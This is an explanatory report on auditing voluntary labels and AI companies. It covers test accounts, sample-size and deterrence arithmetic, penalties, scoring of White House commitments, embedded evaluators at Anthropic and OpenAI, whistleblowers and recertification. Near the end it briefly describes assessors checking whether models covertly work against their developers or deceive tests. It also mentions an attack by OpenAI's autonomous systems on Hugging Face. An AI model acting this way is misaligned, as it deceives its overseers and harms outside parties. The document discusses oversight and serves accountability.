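AI companies often make it difficult even to rewrite criteria as claims that can be checked. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" these companies is premature, because they don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around such claims. Cotra is writing about the danger that people lose control of AI, which nobody yet knows how to measure. The criteria of an ordinary label are easier to rewrite, as three from the Swiss Digital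 Initiative's catalogue show. The time limit and percentage are only illustrations, and a scheme owner would have to choose and defend its own.

| Criterion | Observable claim | Evidence against it | Outside source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42: users can ask a person to review an algorithm's output | A person answers every request within ten working days and can change the output | A request that gets no answer, or only an automatic one | Requests from test accounts |
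| 25: policies exist to keep systems fair | Error rates for women and men differ by at most two percentage points | A larger difference than chance can explain | Test cases that the auditor collects |
| 37: "non-discriminating access to all its potential users" | Two people who ask for the same service at the same moment get the same offer | Offers that differ more than chance can explain | Paired test accounts |

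### Two accounts and one hotel room

The Digital Trust Label has no explicit criterion on price discrimination, though Criterion 37 comes closest. Swiss Digital Initiative's *A first of its kind* explains that the label's fairness criteria mainly concern how algorithms operate, so it seems reasonable to apply Criterion 37 to an algorithm that sets prices. But a company could reply that a customer who pays more still has access.

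The scheme owner has to set the rule before the test. For a travel website, the rule might be that two adults who request the same room for the same nights at the same time get the same price and the same choice of rooms, except for discounts the company lists publicly.

An auditor then opens accounts in pairs. Both accounts in a pair use the same type of phone, city and payment method, but the auditor spends two weeks browsing luxury hotels with one and hostels with the other. The auditor then requests a price with each account, a few seconds apart, tossing a coin to decide which goes first. Prices can change within those seconds, and some companies test different prices on random customers, so the auditor also runs control pairs, in which both accounts have the same history, to see how often prices differ without a difference in history.

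Suppose there are 300 pairs of each kind. Prices differ in six of the control pairs and 20 of the test pairs, and in 16 of those 20 the account with the luxury history gets the higher price. If browsing history had no effect, either account would be equally likely to get the higher price, as with heads and tails. The chance of at least 16 heads in 20 tosses is:

6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.6%

The auditor has good evidence that the website uses browsing history to set prices.

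*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* recommends treating an audit as a hypothesis test and compares the starting assumption to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that the company complies, the threshold for rejecting that presumption determines how often a compliant company is falsely accused. The scheme owner should set this threshold in advance, for example at 1%. Even at that threshold, an auditor who tests ten traits separately has almost a 10% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096), so the auditor should repeat any test that gives a suspicious result, using new accounts, before accusing the company.

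A company might also recognise the test accounts and treat them well, as Volkswagen's software detected laboratory tests. Real customers who agree to make the same request at the same time would be harder to spot, but also harder to match with one another. Test accounts may break a website's terms of use. A label contract can allow the scheme's auditors to use such accounts, but a journalist should take legal advice first.

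### How many cases to check

A single difference in price does little to prove that an organisation has broken its criteria. For other criteria, one case is enough to show a breach, for example an urgent message to the medical chatbot that no nurse read within the hour. For these criteria, the auditor can calculate how many cases to check.

If 5% of cases break the rule, each random check has a 95% chance of missing the problem. The chance that 59 checks all miss it is:

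0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

So 59 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. Rarer breaches need many more:

| Share of cases that break the rule | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same arithmetic tells an auditor what a clean result means. After n checks without a breach, the highest breach rate p that is still plausible, at the same 95% level, satisfies:

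(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

An auditor who finds no breaches in 300 urgent conversations can say that the breach rate is probably below 1%, but not that it is zero. If the chatbot handles 200,000 urgent conversations a year, up to 2,000 patients a year could still be waiting too long.

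These figures assume that the auditor recognises every breach in the sample. If the auditor overlooks half of them, a true rate of 5% looks like 2.5%, and the number of checks needed rises from 59 to 119. The figures also assume a random sample from a complete list. A company that supplies the list can leave out its worst cases, so the auditor should compare the total with an independent count. For instance, the company's bill from its language model supplier would give some idea of how many conversations took place.

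### When cheating pays

Finding breaches won't prevent them unless the company expects to lose more than it gains. A manager who weighs the odds will keep a criterion only if:

chance of a check × chance that the check detects the breach × loss if detected > gain from cheating

The loss includes any fine, refunds to customers, and the sales that disappear with the label. Suppose the scheme checks a company with a probability of 20% a year, and each check detects half of all breaches. Then:

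0.2 × 0.5 × loss > gain

loss > 10 × gain

If the chatbot company saves €60,000 a year by leaving Sundays unstaffed and has a 10% chance of being caught each year, the penalty must exceed €600,000 to deter it. Losing the label for a year is not enough if the label brings in €300,000 of profit a year. If the scheme instead checked every year with a method that detects 80% of breaches, the expected loss would be €240,000 a year, four times what the company saves.

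Auditing cannot deter a breach that is worth more to the company than everything it could lose, because neither chance can exceed 100%. The only remedies for a voluntary scheme are a bigger penalty in its contract or a regulator who can impose one. The formula also applies only to companies that break criteria deliberately. If the cause is bad management, as it may have been in some Bangladeshi factories, practical help may prevent more breaches than the threat of a penalty.

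### Penalties that a certifier will use

A certifier that withdraws a label risks losing clients and exposing its earlier mistake. Energy Star's certifiers face both risks when they report a failure. The holder may also sue. If the breach was small, removing the label can seem unfair even to a certifier with no money at stake.

A severe penalty that the certifier rarely imposes can deter less than a milder one that companies expect. Suppose losing the label would cost a company €1 million, but the certifier withdraws it for only one in ten proven breaches. The average loss per proven breach is then €100,000. If the certifier instead imposed a three-month suspension costing €200,000 for nine in ten proven breaches, the average loss would be €180,000.

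A scheme could therefore begin by publishing its finding and setting a deadline, then add extra checks at the holder's expense, suspend the label for the product concerned, and finally withdraw the label and ban the holder from reapplying for a year or two. It should be able to skip the early stages if the harm is serious. Each stage should follow automatically once the deadline passes, so that the certifier's sales staff cannot negotiate over it. A holder that concealed a breach should face a heavier penalty than one that reported it, or companies will have no reason to report their own failures.

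Graded penalties can be too lenient. A company could break a criterion every year and avoid heavier penalties by fixing each breach within the deadline, so repeated breaches should count together.

### Scoring companies from public records

Outsiders with no power over a company can still compare its promises with what it publishes. In 2023 the White House began collecting eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including testing models for danger and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

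The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording as far as possible. The promise to prioritise research on risks to society, for example, became four indicators, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The researchers searched by hand and with a language model, and counted only information available by the end of 2024.

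The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. If every indicator counts equally, OpenAI met 25 of the 30 and Apple met four. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

A zero can mean that a company broke its promise or that it published nothing about keeping it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good security reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some signatories hardly develop models, so the promise to protect weights barely applied to them. Apple did not sign until July 2024, so it had about five months to report what it had done.

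A high score is also weak evidence of a company's conduct, though the ranking measures disclosure well. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly so that each company would control its own score. This is fair to the companies, but a company could gain points by describing its work well.

An outsider who wants to find breaches needs the kinds of evidence that the study left out, such as court documents, incident reports and interviews with former employees. A third score would also help. It would record whether there is evidence that a company kept a promise, evidence that it broke it, or no evidence either way. Journalists could then ask companies about the promises in the last group. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could report what they have done for each commitment six months after making it.

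### Assessors inside AI companies

Some evidence exists only inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work there with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. These evaluators study the dangers of advanced AI and do not award labels, but the terms of their access show what an auditor can expect to negotiate.

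On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work with this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six METR employees equipment and workspace and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication.

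METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but have to rely on METR's account of what it showed.

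METR used its freedom to disagree. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

That disagreement is some evidence against the harshest critics. A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Publishing an awkward finding shows some independence of judgement, but it doesn't answer the objection about authority. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its government supervisor, Anthropic could end the arrangement.

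Funding is a problem too. Anthropic has also brought in the consulting firm Accenture, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for this work but says pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat experiment suggests that Anthropic is right.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the details:

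| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
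| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks without pay, one public report |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

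Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar rights to redact and some further limits. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

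Transluce says that this is not comparable to an employee's access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz is pleased that the programme exists but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right, because OpenAI admitted the assessors voluntarily, and an employee who couldn't read internal messages would struggle to do the job.

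Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. When the assessment is for a label, the eventual report should still count the problem as a breach and give the date the company fixed it.

Few readers of a SOC 2 report or a factory audit can find out what the auditor asked for and did not get. Letting auditors disclose this would place little burden on a company and would improve almost any audit report.

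### Employees who report a breach

An employee may know that nobody reads urgent messages on Sundays long before an auditor thinks to check. OpenAI's terms make it difficult for employees to pass such information to an assessor. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can obtain company statements about things they learn informally. Both procedures help the assessor, but an employee who fears dismissal is unlikely to want the company to know about the contact.

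Legal protection for whistleblowers may not cover reports of every broken criterion. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, including consumer protection. It might cover an employee who reports that a company misled consumers with a label, but breaking a voluntary criterion is not in itself illegal.

The scheme owner can fill part of this gap through the label contract. The contract could:

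- give employees and contractors a way to reach the scheme owner, anonymously if they wish, without going through the company;
- forbid the company to punish such reports or use confidentiality agreements against them;
- treat retaliation as a serious breach, even if the original report turns out to be mistaken;
- require the company to justify any dismissal that soon follows a report.

Such a contract makes retaliation more expensive, but it cannot give a dismissed employee their job back, so it can only supplement legal protection.

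Auditors should treat a report from an employee as a lead rather than proof. If somebody says that nurses are absent on Sundays, the auditor should sample Sunday conversations and base the finding on the logs. This protects the company from a false accusation and may also hide the source. But if auditors look at Sundays only after a tip, managers in a small company will soon guess who gave it. Auditors should therefore routinely examine unusual days and cases, so that a targeted check doesn't reveal the source.

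### Trade secrets and cost

An auditor can check many criteria by sending a system requests and recording the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should have at least this much access. Such tests work on different types of algorithm and cost less than a full inspection. They also don't reveal the code or training data, which helps answer companies' frequent objection that an audit would expose their technology. But the tests cannot show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

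If an auditor needs internal records, the company can show them in confidence and let the auditor publish the result. A finding that nurses read 51 of 59 urgent messages on time, for example, reveals no trade secret. Anthropic had a better case for secrecy because evidence about how it speeds up its research could help competitors, but few labels depend on that kind of evidence.

Cost is the more serious objection. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their capacity to evaluate advanced AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A small company with a chatbot could not afford a similar investment, but it doesn't need one, since checking 59 log entries might take a day or two.

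A scheme with 43 criteria can save money by thoroughly testing a few each year, chosen at random, but it must then raise the penalty for breaches. If it tests five, each criterion has about a 12% chance of being checked. If the tests detect half of all breaches, the penalty must be more than about 17 times the gain from a breach, compared with ten times when the chance of a check is 20%. Every year, the scheme should also check any criterion that protects patients from serious harm, whether or not it is selected at random.

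### When the system changes

Suppose an auditor finds no breach in 300 checks of a company's chatbot, which suggests a breach rate below 1%. If the company then replaces the language model behind the chatbot, that estimate applies only to the old version, because the auditor has not checked the new one.

The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment when a company substantially modifies a high-risk system. A label needs an equally clear rule about what counts as a substantial change. Reasonable triggers for recertification would be a new underlying model, retraining on different data, use by a new group of people, or a different threshold for decisions such as which messages are urgent. Full recertification after every small update would be too expensive and might discourage companies from fixing faults. For minor changes, a scheme could repeat a short set of tests, adding new cases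 each time so that the company cannot pass just by tuning the system to the old ones.

Companies may not report every change, and may not know about some. A company that rents its language model from a supplier needs a contract that requires the supplier to announce updates. The scheme owner can also send the same questions from ordinary accounts every week. A sudden shift in the answers would be a good reason to ask what had changed, though it would not prove a breach.

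Even testing every released version comes too late to check criteria about how a company develops AI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An auditor would have to examine the company's conduct while it was still building the model and using it internally.

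METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and gives the period it assessed, 16 February to 16 March. Certificates could also give the dates of their tests, and name the version tested, so that buyers could see whether a certificate still described the product on sale.
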